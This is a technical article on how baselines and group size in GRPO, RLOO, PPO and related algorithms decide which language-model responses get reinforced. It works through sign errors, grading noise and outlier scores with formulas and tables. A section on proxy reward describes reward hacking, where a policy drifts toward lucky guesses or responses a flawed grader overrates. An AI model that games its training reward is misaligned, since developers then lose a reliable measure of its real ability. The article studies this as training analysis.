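# Group size, estimated baselines and which responses get reinforced when language models are trained

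## How a baseline turns rewards into reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training large language models. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful in conversation and better at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

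Whether a reward is high or low depends on what it is compared with, so most algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward before they update the model. The difference is the response's advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The natural baseline is the average reward the model would earn if it answered the same prompt endlessly. Algorithms can only estimate that average, often from a handful of sampled responses. When the estimate is too low, a below-average response can get a positive advantage and become more likely. How often this happens, and whether it does lasting damage, depends on how the algorithm calculates the update.

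### The policy gradient and the baseline identity

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, so *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action. This simpler view is enough to track the sign of the advantage.

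The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The difficulty is that a reward carries no instructions. A program that checks a mathematical answer returns 1 or 0, with no hint of which parameters to alter. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms, named REINFORCE, that get round this. In current notation, after the policy has written y and received the reward R(y), the parameters θ change by

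Δθ = α · (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where α is the learning rate and b the baseline. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket, which Williams called the offset reinforcement and later authors call the advantage, fixes how far to go in that direction and whether to go forwards or backwards.

Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate, the average of these updates equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. The proof needs one condition on the baseline: given the prompt and the current parameters, b must not depend on the response. Its contribution to the average update is then

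E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

with the sums running over all responses. The derivative of a logarithm puts π in the denominator, where it cancels against the π that weights the average. What remains is the derivative of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is 1 whatever the parameters are.

Suppose a policy has only two responses, A with reward 0.4 and B with reward 0.6, and produces each half the time. Its only parameter is the probability of A. The expected reward falls by 0.2 for each unit of probability moved from B to A, so with α = 1 the correct update is −0.2.

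| Baseline | Update if the policy writes A | Update if the policy writes B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 (true average) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All three baselines give the same average update, but the individual updates differ. With a baseline of 0.3, the worse response becomes more likely every time the policy writes it, and the larger correction when the policy writes B makes up for this. With the true average as the baseline, both samples give the same update, so there is no noise. The updates agree exactly only because the example is so small, but in general an admissible baseline affects the sign and scatter of individual updates and does not change their mean. Williams's theorem gives no reason to prefer one admissible baseline to another. He reported only a general belief that comparison with a running estimate of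 past rewards worked better.

### Four estimates of the same number

In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) call an algorithm that subtracts the policy's true average reward an oracle, because no practical algorithm has access to that number. Common methods subtract different estimates of it instead.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. For its baseline it commonly relies on a second network, the value network or critic, which learns by squared error to predict the reward still to come. When the only reward arrives at the end of the response and the algorithm does not discount it, the advantage of the response as a whole is

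A = R(y) − V(x)

where V(x) is the critic's prediction from the prompt alone. PPO actually computes an advantage for every token, and a critic has errors of its own kind. It is also expensive, being typically about as large as the policy.

The other three methods do without a critic and sample a group of G responses to the same prompt. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, worked on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points. Their network proposed several tours for each set of 20 points, and the other tours supplied the baseline for each one. The idea was not quite new: Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit the mean of the other samples to work by Mnih and Rezende from 2016. Ahmadian and colleagues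 carried the method over to language models under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. Writing R_i for the reward of response i, its advantage is

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

The baseline excludes the response's own reward, and the policy samples the responses independently, so Williams's condition holds. The gradient estimate is therefore unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

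Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they sampled 64 responses per question. They took the mean of the whole group as the baseline and then divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the division distorts the objective, along with a separate division by the length of the response. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both and keeps the centred advantage:

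A_i = R_i − mean

Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks Williams's condition because it includes the response's own reward, but the effect is small. Liu and colleagues show that the RLOO advantage is exactly G/(G − 1) times the centred one. The average centred update therefore points along the true gradient but is shorter, at three quarters of the full length when G = 4 and 63/64 when G = 64. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

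Suppose the policy's true average reward on a prompt is 0.45, and one of its responses scores 0.4. That response is slightly below average, so its advantage should be −0.05. Now suppose the policy sampled it in a group with three other responses, which scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Method | Baseline | Advantage of the response scoring 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| PPO, if the critic predicts 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
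| PPO, if the critic predicts 0.35 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Dr. GRPO (centred) | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| RLOO (leave-one-out) | 0.27 | +0.13 |
| GRPO (normalised) | 0.30, then division by 0.071 | +1.41 |

The last figure uses the population standard deviation. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. They average 0.005, whose square root is 0.071. If their sum were divided by G − 1 instead of G, the last figure would be +1.22.

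The three group methods always give the advantage the same sign, because their advantages differ only by positive factors. Switching between them therefore cannot correct a wrong sign, but it can change the size of the advantage a great deal. In this case, the normalised advantage is fourteen times the centred one. Such differences in size affect training in ways that need separate treatment.

All four responses in the group scored below 0.45. With the true average as baseline, every one of them would have lost probability. But the centred advantages within a group must sum to zero, so in a mixed group, meaning one whose rewards are not all equal, at least one response always has a positive advantage. (A group with equal rewards produces no update.) Zhou and colleagues show the same thing by rewriting the leave-one-out gradient as an average over pairs of responses, in which each pair contributes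 according to the difference between its two rewards. The response that scored 0.4 beat the others by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average of those margins is its advantage of 0.13, regardless of whether the whole group was unusually weak.

### Three things that go by the name of a spurious advantage

The advantage of +0.10 in this example is wrong only because the policy's true average is 0.45. If the true average were 0.30, the same four scores would have given the response the correct advantage. If the score of 0.4 was itself a misjudgement, there is a different error, in the reward. Papers on GRPO describe all of these cases as spurious, inflated or inverted advantages, although their causes and remedies differ.

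A *sampling sign error* is a wrong sign that arises because the baseline differs from the policy's true average reward. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, separate it out by adding and subtracting the true average μ:

R_i − b = (R_i − μ) + (μ − b)

In the running example, the first bracket, the true advantage, is −0.05. The second bracket, the baseline's error, is 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15, which is large enough to make the estimated advantage positive. The error can also be negative and discourage a response that should have been reinforced. *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives an example in which the same response has a positive advantage in a group of eight and a negative one in a group of four. It proposes centring rewards on the group's median instead of its mean, because outliers affect the median less. Sign errors from sampling arise by chance, and a large enough group makes the baseline as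 accurate as desired.

A *grading sign error* arises from an incorrect reward, given either to the response itself or to others in its group. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a setting prone to this error, in which the model trains on questions without known answers and the most common answer among its own responses serves as the label. If three of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, two give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the label is wrong. The three responses that match it receive reward 1 and a centred advantage of +0.625, while the two correct responses receive an advantage of −0.375. A better baseline would not correct this, because even if the baseline were the policy's exact average reward under that label, the wrong answer's reward would be above it and the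 right answer's below it.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use the term for a subtler case, in which the model guesses the correct answer. This can happen when a task has few possible answers, or when a search agent has a budget large enough to reach the same answer along many paths. GRPO gives the lucky guess the same high advantage as a reasoned solution. That is correct if only the final answer matters, but if the reward is meant to measure the ability to work the answer out, the score is wrong and the policy drifts towards guessing.

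*Relative credit* is a positive advantage for a response that is bad in absolute terms but better than the policy's average. Garg and colleagues consider it a fault because they think a failed response should never receive a positive learning signal. In their setting, rewards are graded and a negative score means failure. They observe that when most of a group fails badly, a milder failure scores above the group mean and becomes more likely. Their method, CoRPO, prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above a fixed threshold of correctness.

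Reinforcing the less bad of two failures raises the expected reward, which is the purpose of the update, even though the objection to it is intuitive. Suppose a policy fails on every attempt at some prompt, scoring −2 on 90% of attempts and −1 on the other 10%. Its average score is −1.9, so the milder failure has a true advantage of +0.9. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the worse failure to the milder one raises the expected reward by 0.01. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so it cannot make every failure less likely at once, and at this stage it can only improve by making the milder failure more likely.

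A fixed baseline of 0 also raises the probability of the milder failure on average, even though it gives both failures negative advantages. This is because a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged. In this example, the milder failure has a reward of −1 and the worse one −2, and the parameter is the probability of the milder failure, currently 10%. With a baseline of 0, the update is −10 on the 10% of occasions when the policy writes the milder failure and about +2.2 on the other 90%, which averages to +1. The average update is also +1 when the baseline is the true average reward of −1.9. The milder failure gains probability with that baseline because it scores above it, and with a baseline of 0 because the algorithm pushes the more common failure down so much more often.

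The objection is partly right, because the two schemes do differ in single steps. A threshold above all the sampled scores lowers the probability of every response the policy has just sampled and raises the probability of others, which Garg and colleagues see as a benefit for exploration. When the threshold sets the baseline in some groups but not in others, the baseline depends on the sampled rewards, and the average update changes too. They intend this bias, and they report that models trained with it on coding tasks did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and that those trained with it on mathematics did better on coding. These results are evidence about how well the models generalise, but they do not show that relative credit moves the policy away from higher reward.

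A positive advantage for a failure is also worrying in two cases. First, the gradient is local, so a policy may improve step by step towards a kind of failure that earns partial credit but from which it cannot improve further. Second, the scores Garg and colleagues consider often come from a language model acting as judge, whose distinctions between failures may mean little. If a response scored −1 is really no better than one scored −2, its positive advantage comes from a grading error rather than a real difference in quality.

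### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Grading errors are possible because a score is distinct from the quality it is meant to measure. The score used in training is the proxy reward. The quality itself, such as the usefulness of an answer or the soundness of a proof, is the true reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises during training while the true reward stalls or falls.

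How much the two can differ depends partly on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every score on a given prompt would fit the human comparisons equally well. A score learned this way therefore has no natural zero to separate success from failure, and an absolute threshold has to come from outside the comparisons. Subtracting a baseline removes the arbitrary constant, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages suit the comparative nature of reward models.

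In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code. Liu and colleagues use the simplest version, which gives 1 to a response containing the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer that the checker marks as wrong can never receive relative credit, because 0 cannot exceed the mean of a group of zeros and ones. GRPO has become the standard method for RLVR, but it can also use a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues first ran it with one whose training data came from rule-based judgements of correctness.

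A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen, and training pulls the policy away from such text. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the model that training started with. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial, because responses lose coherence when the policy optimises the reward model without it. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty on the grounds that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy changes, and many RLVR implementations now do the same. Their argument is sound regarding the checker's accuracy, but an accurate checker may still not measure everything the developer wants. The lucky guesses described by Wang and colleagues, for example, pass a correct checker.

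An accurate baseline does not correct errors in the proxy reward. Even after subtracting the exact average of the proxy reward, the average update follows the proxy's gradient, so if the proxy scores a flawed response above a sound one, training will make the policy favor the flawed response.

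## The odds that a poor response scores above its group

In the example with a true average of 0.45, all four sampled responses scored below that average, and the best of them got a positive advantage by mistake. How often this happens depends on the group size and the shape of the reward distribution. If rewards follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), an exact formula gives the probability for a single prompt and a fixed policy that generates G independent responses.

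### Normally distributed rewards

Let σ be the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on the prompt and μ, as before, their true average. The true advantage, R_i − μ, has variance σ². The centred advantage, R_i − mean, has the smaller variance σ²(G − 1)/G, because the response's own reward makes up 1/G of the mean and pulls the baseline towards itself. The covariance of the two is also σ²(G − 1)/G, so their correlation is

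ρ = √((G − 1)/G)

A formula that Sheppard published in 1899 turns this correlation into an error rate: two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Picture an arrow that points in a random direction on a flat surface, and two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The arrow's shadows on the two lines behave like the two variables. They have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines. Every direction is equally likely, so the probability is twice that angle divided by the full circle. For the advantages this gives

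P(wrong sign) = arcsin(1/√G)/π

In a group of two responses, both rewards fall on the same side of μ half the time. One of the two responses then gets an advantage with the wrong sign, because the advantages in a pair are always opposite. Any given response therefore has a 25% chance of getting the wrong sign, which matches the formula.

The rate is the same for responses below the average as for those above it, so a below-average response in a group of eight has an 11.5% chance of a positive advantage. That chance depends heavily on how far below average the response is. Its advantage is positive exactly when it scores above the average of the other G − 1 responses. That average varies around μ with standard deviation σ/√(G − 1), so a response d standard deviations below μ gets a positive advantage with probability Φ(−d√(G − 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

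| Group size | Wrong signs, all responses | Chance of a positive advantage, 0.1 SD below average | 0.5 SD below | 1 SD below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 43% | 19% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 11.5% | 40% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.0% | 35% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| 64 | 4.0% | 21% | under 0.01% | practically zero |

Most responses that get the wrong sign are therefore close to average, where the sign matters least. In a group of eight, these responses are on average 0.22 standard deviations from μ, compared with 0.80 for all responses. They make up 11.5% of the responses but only 3.2% of the total absolute true advantage. In a group of two they account for 14.6% of it, so very small groups also produce errors that matter. For the largest groups in the table, halving the error rate takes about four times as many responses.

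These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. If a policy fails on 90% of attempts and succeeds on 10%, with rewards that vary slightly around 0 for failures and 1 for successes, its true average reward is about 0.1. In 81% of pairs both responses are failures, and the slightly better one gets a positive advantage. The overall rate of wrong signs at G = 2 is therefore 41%, not 25%. At G = 8 it is a little over 20%, because 43% of groups contain no successes and about half the failures in such a group score above its mean. The centred advantages in those groups are as small as the differences between the rewards, but the positive ones still have the wrong sign.

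### Adding noise in the grades

So far the reward has measured quality perfectly. Now let each score be the response's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The reliable share L is the fraction of the score's variance on the prompt that comes from true quality. The advantage that ought to count is now the response's quality minus the policy's average quality. Its correlation with the centred advantage is √(L(G − 1)/G), so

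P(wrong sign) = arccos(√(L(G − 1)/G))/π

| Group size | L = 1 (perfect grading) | L = 0.8 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 22% | 29% |
| 8 | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 16 | 8% | 17% | 26% |
| 64 | 4% | 15% | 25% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 25% |

A larger group reduces only the sampling part of the error. When half the variance is reliable, going from 8 responses to 64 lowers the rate of wrong signs by less than two percentage points, and no group size brings it below 25%. An unlimited group with reliable share L produces wrong signs at the same rate as a perfectly graded group of 1/(1 − L) responses, which is ten responses for L = 0.9, five for L = 0.8 and two for L = 0.5.

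Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived a related formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. They compare each response with the true mean quality of its own group, not with the policy's average, so their calculation leaves out sampling errors. For a response one standard deviation from its group's mean, they find that the sign is correct with probability Φ(√SNR/√(1 − 1/G)), where SNR is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the grading error. At G = 8, this probability is 78% for an SNR of 0.5, 86% for 1 and 98% for 4. An SNR of 1 corresponds to L = 0.5, where their error rate is 14%, compared with 27% in the table. Their rate is lower mainly because they chose a response well away from the mean. They call the figure optimistic, since most responses lie closer to the mean.

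A simulation in *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) also shows errors concentrating near the mean. It takes eight partial solutions, each with a known probability of leading to a correct answer, and scores each one by its success rate over sampled continuations. When the eight were close in quality, the chance of placing them all on the correct side of the mean was below 50%, even with 512 continuations. The test is strict, since one error among the eight counts as failure. But close calls matter here because they include steps that make small but real progress.

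Grading each response several times can lower the error rate more than enlarging the group. If a grader scores each response k times with independent errors and takes the average, the reliable share rises from L to kL/(1 + (k − 1)L). Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies this standard result to panels of reviewers. Four gradings per response raise the reliable share from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the error rate in a group of eight from 27% to 18%. Using the same 32 gradings on a group of 32 responses, one each, would lower it only to 25.5%.

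The gain depends on the errors being independent, and a language model acting as judge may repeat the same error. Zheng and colleagues had three language models judge 60 travel plans, each in 55 versions that differed in wording, order or layout but not in content. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash with its randomness turned off, always gave identical text the same score. But for high-quality plans for eight travellers, its scores varied across versions with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Averaging repeated scores of the same text would have removed none of this variation. Adding judges helps only as far as their biases differ. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent ones.

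Zheng and colleagues also warn that errors are often correlated across the responses to a prompt, which they expect to make signs less reliable. Whether it does depends on how the errors are correlated. Subtracting the baseline removes an error that is the same for every response to a prompt, but not a preference for long answers, which raises some scores in the group more than others and, unlike a random error, favours the same kind of response in every group.

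### How much of the top score is luck

The highest-scoring response in a group gets the largest advantage, so it matters how good that response is. If scores are normally distributed, the top response beats the mean by an expected 0.56 standard deviations in a group of two, 1.03 in a group of four, 1.42 in a group of eight and 1.77 in a group of sixteen. The lead grows without limit as groups get larger, but more and more slowly.

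With normal noise, the expected quality of a response that scores y is μ + L(y − μ), so on average a fraction L of any lead reflects better quality and the rest is a lucky grade. In a group of eight with L = 0.8, the lead of 1.42 consists of 1.14 of quality and 0.28 of luck. With L = 0.5, quality and luck each contribute 0.71. Arbuzov identifies the luck with the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

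The proportions do not change with group size, so the quality part grows along with the lead. The risk that the top response is actually worse than the policy's average falls accordingly:

| Group size | Expected lead of the top score (SD) | Chance that the top response is below average in quality, L = 1 | The same chance, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6% | 20% |
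| 8 | 1.42 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.002% | 6% |

With perfect grading, the top response is below average only if every response is, which has probability 1/2^G. At L = 0.5, the probability is exactly 1/(G + 1). The top response is therefore less likely to be below average in larger groups, even though the error rate over all responses stays above 25%. The remaining errors fall on responses in the middle of the group.

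*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent normal noise. Optimising this proxy partly selects for noise, so the true reward ends up lower than the proxy would predict, but it still rises whenever the proxy rises. Ordinary random error in the grades therefore slows learning without making the true reward fall. The true reward did eventually fall in the paper's experiments, so something else must have contributed, such as errors that depend on the response or have a different distribution.

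Heavy-tailed errors are one such case. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under any bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the expected quality of responses changes if only those scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is then raised. Each score is the sum of quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and quality does not, the expected quality of the responses that pass falls back to the overall average, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without bound.

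Taking the top score of a group is like setting a threshold that rises with group size. Suppose a flaw in the grader adds a huge bonus to 1% of responses, regardless of their quality. A group of eight has an 8% chance of containing such a response, a group of 64 has a 47% chance, and a group of 500 almost always contains one. Whenever a group contains one, it gets the top score, so in very large groups the top score is almost unrelated to quality.

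To see how a real reward model's scores are distributed, Kwa and colleagues had the chat model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal, though the test covers only one reward model and text from a policy that had not trained against it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their results assume errors independent of quality, an assumption that practice seems to violate. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that extreme scores are to be expected, because a reward model's training loss always falls a little further when the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens, so nothing in the loss stops the scores from growing. This argument is weaker evidence than the measured scores, because scores can be unlimited without having heavy tails, as in a normal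 distribution.

### One extreme score among eight

An extreme score also affects the other responses in the group, because they share its baseline. For example, suppose seven responses score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and an eighth should score 0.55. With correct grading the mean is 0.55, which is also the policy's true average in this example. If the grader mistakenly gives the eighth response −3, the mean drops to 0.11 and all seven others have positive advantages.

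| Response | Centred advantage, correct grading | Centred, with the −3 | Normalised, correct grading | Normalised, with the −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.40 | −0.15 | +0.29 | −1.60 | +0.25 |
| Scores 0.55 | 0 | +0.44 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Scores 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.59 | +1.60 | +0.50 |
| The eighth | 0 | −3.11 | 0 | −2.64 |

The three weakest of the seven now gain probability because of an error in another response's grade, although the grader scored all three correctly. In the normalised version, the gap between the advantages of the best and worst of the seven also shrinks from 3.2 to 0.25, which makes them hard to tell apart.

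Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove a general result in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. An error of size Δ in one score moves the group mean by Δ/G. As the error grows, the normalised advantage of the affected response approaches √(G − 1) in size. The other responses all approach the same advantage, of opposite sign and size 1/√(G − 1), however much their own scores differ. For eight responses these limits are 2.65 and 0.38, and the advantages in the example are already close to them.

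An error in the other direction is more worrying for reward hacking. If the grader gives the eighth response +5, the mean rises to 1.11, so all seven sound responses become less likely and the overrated one becomes more likely. Larger groups dilute each such error. In a group of 64, the mistaken −3 would move the mean by only 0.055, and the advantage would change sign only for responses that score within that distance of the average. But larger groups are also more likely to contain such errors.

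A median baseline, as in *MC-GRPO*, corrects the signs. The median of the eight scores, including the −3, is 0.525, so the three weakest of the other seven get negative advantages again. The scale is still a problem, because *MC-GRPO* divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers. For these scores it is 0.1, so the grader's mistake would give the eighth response an advantage of about −35. Li and colleagues show that no choice of divisor can solve this. If the divisor ignores the outlier, the outlier's advantage grows without limit, and if the divisor grows with the outlier, the differences between the other responses' advantages vanish. Their method therefore also caps how much any single score can count.

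### Rewards with only two values

When a checker gives rewards of only 1 and 0, however, a success can never have a negative advantage and a failure can never have a positive one, because the group mean always lies between the two values. The true advantages have the same signs, since they are 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure, where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The argument works for any reward with two values, including the +1 and −1 that Wang and colleagues use.

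The finite group still affects the size of the advantage. With p = 0.5 and G = 4, a success should have an advantage of 0.5. Its leave-one-out advantage is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many of the other three responses also succeed. These values have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and average 0.5. Sampling can reduce the advantage to zero, when all the responses succeed or all fail, but it can't reverse the sign. *MC-GRPO* measures sign flips by comparing the sign in a small group with the sign computed from 128 responses. With strictly binary rewards, the two signs could differ only where one of the advantages is zero.

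Groups that produce no update are common, and they waste computation but do not reinforce wrong answers. A policy with a 10% success rate fails on all eight attempts 43% of the time. Niu and colleagues found that the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in one of their GRPO runs, as the policy began to solve more prompts on every attempt.

For the earlier policy that succeeds 10% of the time, more than 20% of the signs in a group of eight were wrong when small random differences separated its failures. If the checker rounds those rewards to 0 and 1, no signs are wrong, because all failures get the same reward and none can score above the group average. But rounding also discards real differences between failures, so the policy can no longer learn from one that came closer to success.

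A larger group offers no protection against the grader's mistakes. Suppose the policy never solves a prompt, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. A group of eight contains at least one false success 34% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 96% of the time. In those groups every positive advantage goes to a wrong answer. Each response still has a 5% chance of being a false success, but a larger group gives the policy more chances to produce one, so fewer groups contribute no update. A misgraded response is less harmful than an extreme score in one respect, because it can change the size of the other advantages in its group but not their signs.

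This protection disappears when the reward distinguishes more finely than correct or incorrect. Niu and colleagues add a bonus of at most 0.1 to the binary reward according to each response's rank in the group. If all eight responses are correct and ranked 1 to 8, the rewards run from 1.1 down to 1.0 with a mean of 1.059, and the four lowest-ranked responses have negative advantages. This is an error only if the ranking is wrong. They still limit the penalty on a correct answer to −0.001 and the bonus for a wrong one to +0.001, to keep the policy from unlearning correct solutions.

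### When the reliable share changes

All these rates are for one prompt and one state of the policy. Independence is the easiest assumption to meet, because standard sampling generates each response separately. Responses are not independent if they share a partial solution, or if the algorithm uses their rewards to choose which ones to keep.

The assumption of a fixed policy is more restrictive, because the reliable share, L, depends on how much the policy's responses differ. On a prompt where the variance of true quality is 1 and that of the grading error is 0.25, L is 0.8. If training makes the responses more alike and the variance of quality falls to 0.25 while the grader stays equally noisy, L falls to 0.5, and the error rate in a group of eight rises from 18% to 27%. L also varies across prompts within a single batch, so its average over a dataset can be high even if the signs on some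 prompts are little better than chance.

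## Whether the errors of small groups average out

A response whose reward is half a standard deviation below the policy's average gets a positive advantage in 9.3% of groups of eight. With a leave-one-out baseline, these errors average out exactly over all groups, so small groups make training noisier but do not change the average update. This holds if each reward depends only on its own response and the algorithm applies the advantages unmodified.

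### The leave-one-out baseline is right on average

Fix one response and let the rest of its group vary. Its reward stays the same, while its baseline is the average of G − 1 rewards that the policy drew independently of it. Each of those has the expected value μ, so the baseline does too:

E[A_i | y_i] = R(y_i) − μ

The expected advantage therefore equals the true advantage at every group size, even G = 2. In the earlier example, the response scoring 0.4 had a leave-one-out advantage of +0.13 in one unusually weak group. Its average advantage over all the groups it could have been in is −0.05, which is its true advantage.

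For normally distributed rewards, the balance between right and wrong pushes works out as follows for the response half a standard deviation below average:

| Group size | Groups giving it a positive advantage | Average advantage in those groups (SD) | Average advantage in the other groups (SD) | Overall average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | +0.64 | −1.01 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 19% | +0.32 | −0.70 | −0.5 |
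| 8 | 9.3% | +0.18 | −0.57 | −0.5 |

Small groups produce more wrong signs and larger ones, but they also exaggerate the correct pushes by just enough to compensate.

The average update is correct because the leave-one-out baseline meets Williams's condition. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives a short proof. Sign errors caused by sampling therefore add noise to individual updates but do not bias their average.

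This applies to repeated groups sampled from one fixed policy. In real training, the policy changes after every step, and a long response almost never occurs twice word for word. The errors can still cancel because similar responses move the same parameters, but this takes many small steps. A very large step in a wrong direction could change the policy before later samples correct the error.

Dr. GRPO's centred advantages are smaller by the factor (G − 1)/G, which a higher learning rate can offset only if all groups have the same size. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the factor for conversations with several turns, where each turn has its own group. If some conversations end early, later turns have smaller groups, so their advantages shrink more. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does bias the estimate, as *ViRA* (2026) notes, because the divisor also depends on the response's own reward.

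### A bias within mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to contradict this. They study binary rewards and consider only mixed groups, because the others produce no update. They prove (Theorem 1) that in mixed groups the centred advantage is on average lower than the true advantage when the policy's success rate p on the prompt is below 0.5, higher when p is above 0.5, and equal to it when p is exactly 0.5. They infer that the policy learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. An earlier version of the paper called the estimator "inherently biased" without qualification. The current version limits the claim to mixed groups, and its proof includes the statement that the average error over all groups is zero.

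If a prompt has p = 0.1 and each group has eight attempts, all eight fail in 43% of groups and the other 57% are mixed. The average success rate over all groups is 0.1, and the all-failure groups contribute nothing to it, so the mixed groups must average 0.1/0.57 = 0.176. Their baseline is too high by 0.076 on average, and it is too high in every mixed group because even one success in eight gives 0.125. In the all-failure groups the baseline is 0, which is too low by 0.1. The two errors cancel when weighted by how often they occur.

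A correct answer to this prompt has a true advantage of 0.9, but its expected centred advantage in a mixed group is only 0.7875. To find the source of the shortfall, let K be the number of successes among the other G − 1 responses. The correct answer's advantage is then (G − 1 − K)/G. Its group is mixed unless all the others succeed too, and in that case its advantage is zero. Leaving out zeros does not change a sum, only the number of cases it is divided by. So

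E[A | correct, mixed] = (G − 1)/G × (1 − p)/(1 − p^(G−1))

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the second factor is 0.90000009, slightly above the true advantage of 0.9. The entire shortfall comes from the first factor, 7/8, which is the uniform shrinkage caused by including a response in its own baseline. Leave-one-out removes it. Restricting attention to mixed groups raises the estimated advantage of correct answers here, but only by a negligible amount.

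For wrong answers, by contrast, the expected centred advantage in a mixed group is −(G − 1)/G × p/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). In this example that is −0.168, against a true advantage of −0.1. The leave-one-out estimate is even further off, at −0.192. But a wrong answer has at least one success in its group only 52% of the time. Its leave-one-out advantage averages −0.192 in those groups and is 0 in the rest, so the overall average is −0.1.

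The theorem is correct, but it does not show that training drifts. Uniform groups contribute zero to the update, so the average update over all groups equals the average over mixed groups multiplied by the share of groups that are mixed. For any one prompt, the average update from mixed groups therefore points in the direction of the true gradient. With leave-one-out, it is 1.76 times as large as the true gradient, but only 57% of groups are mixed, so the average over all groups is the right size.

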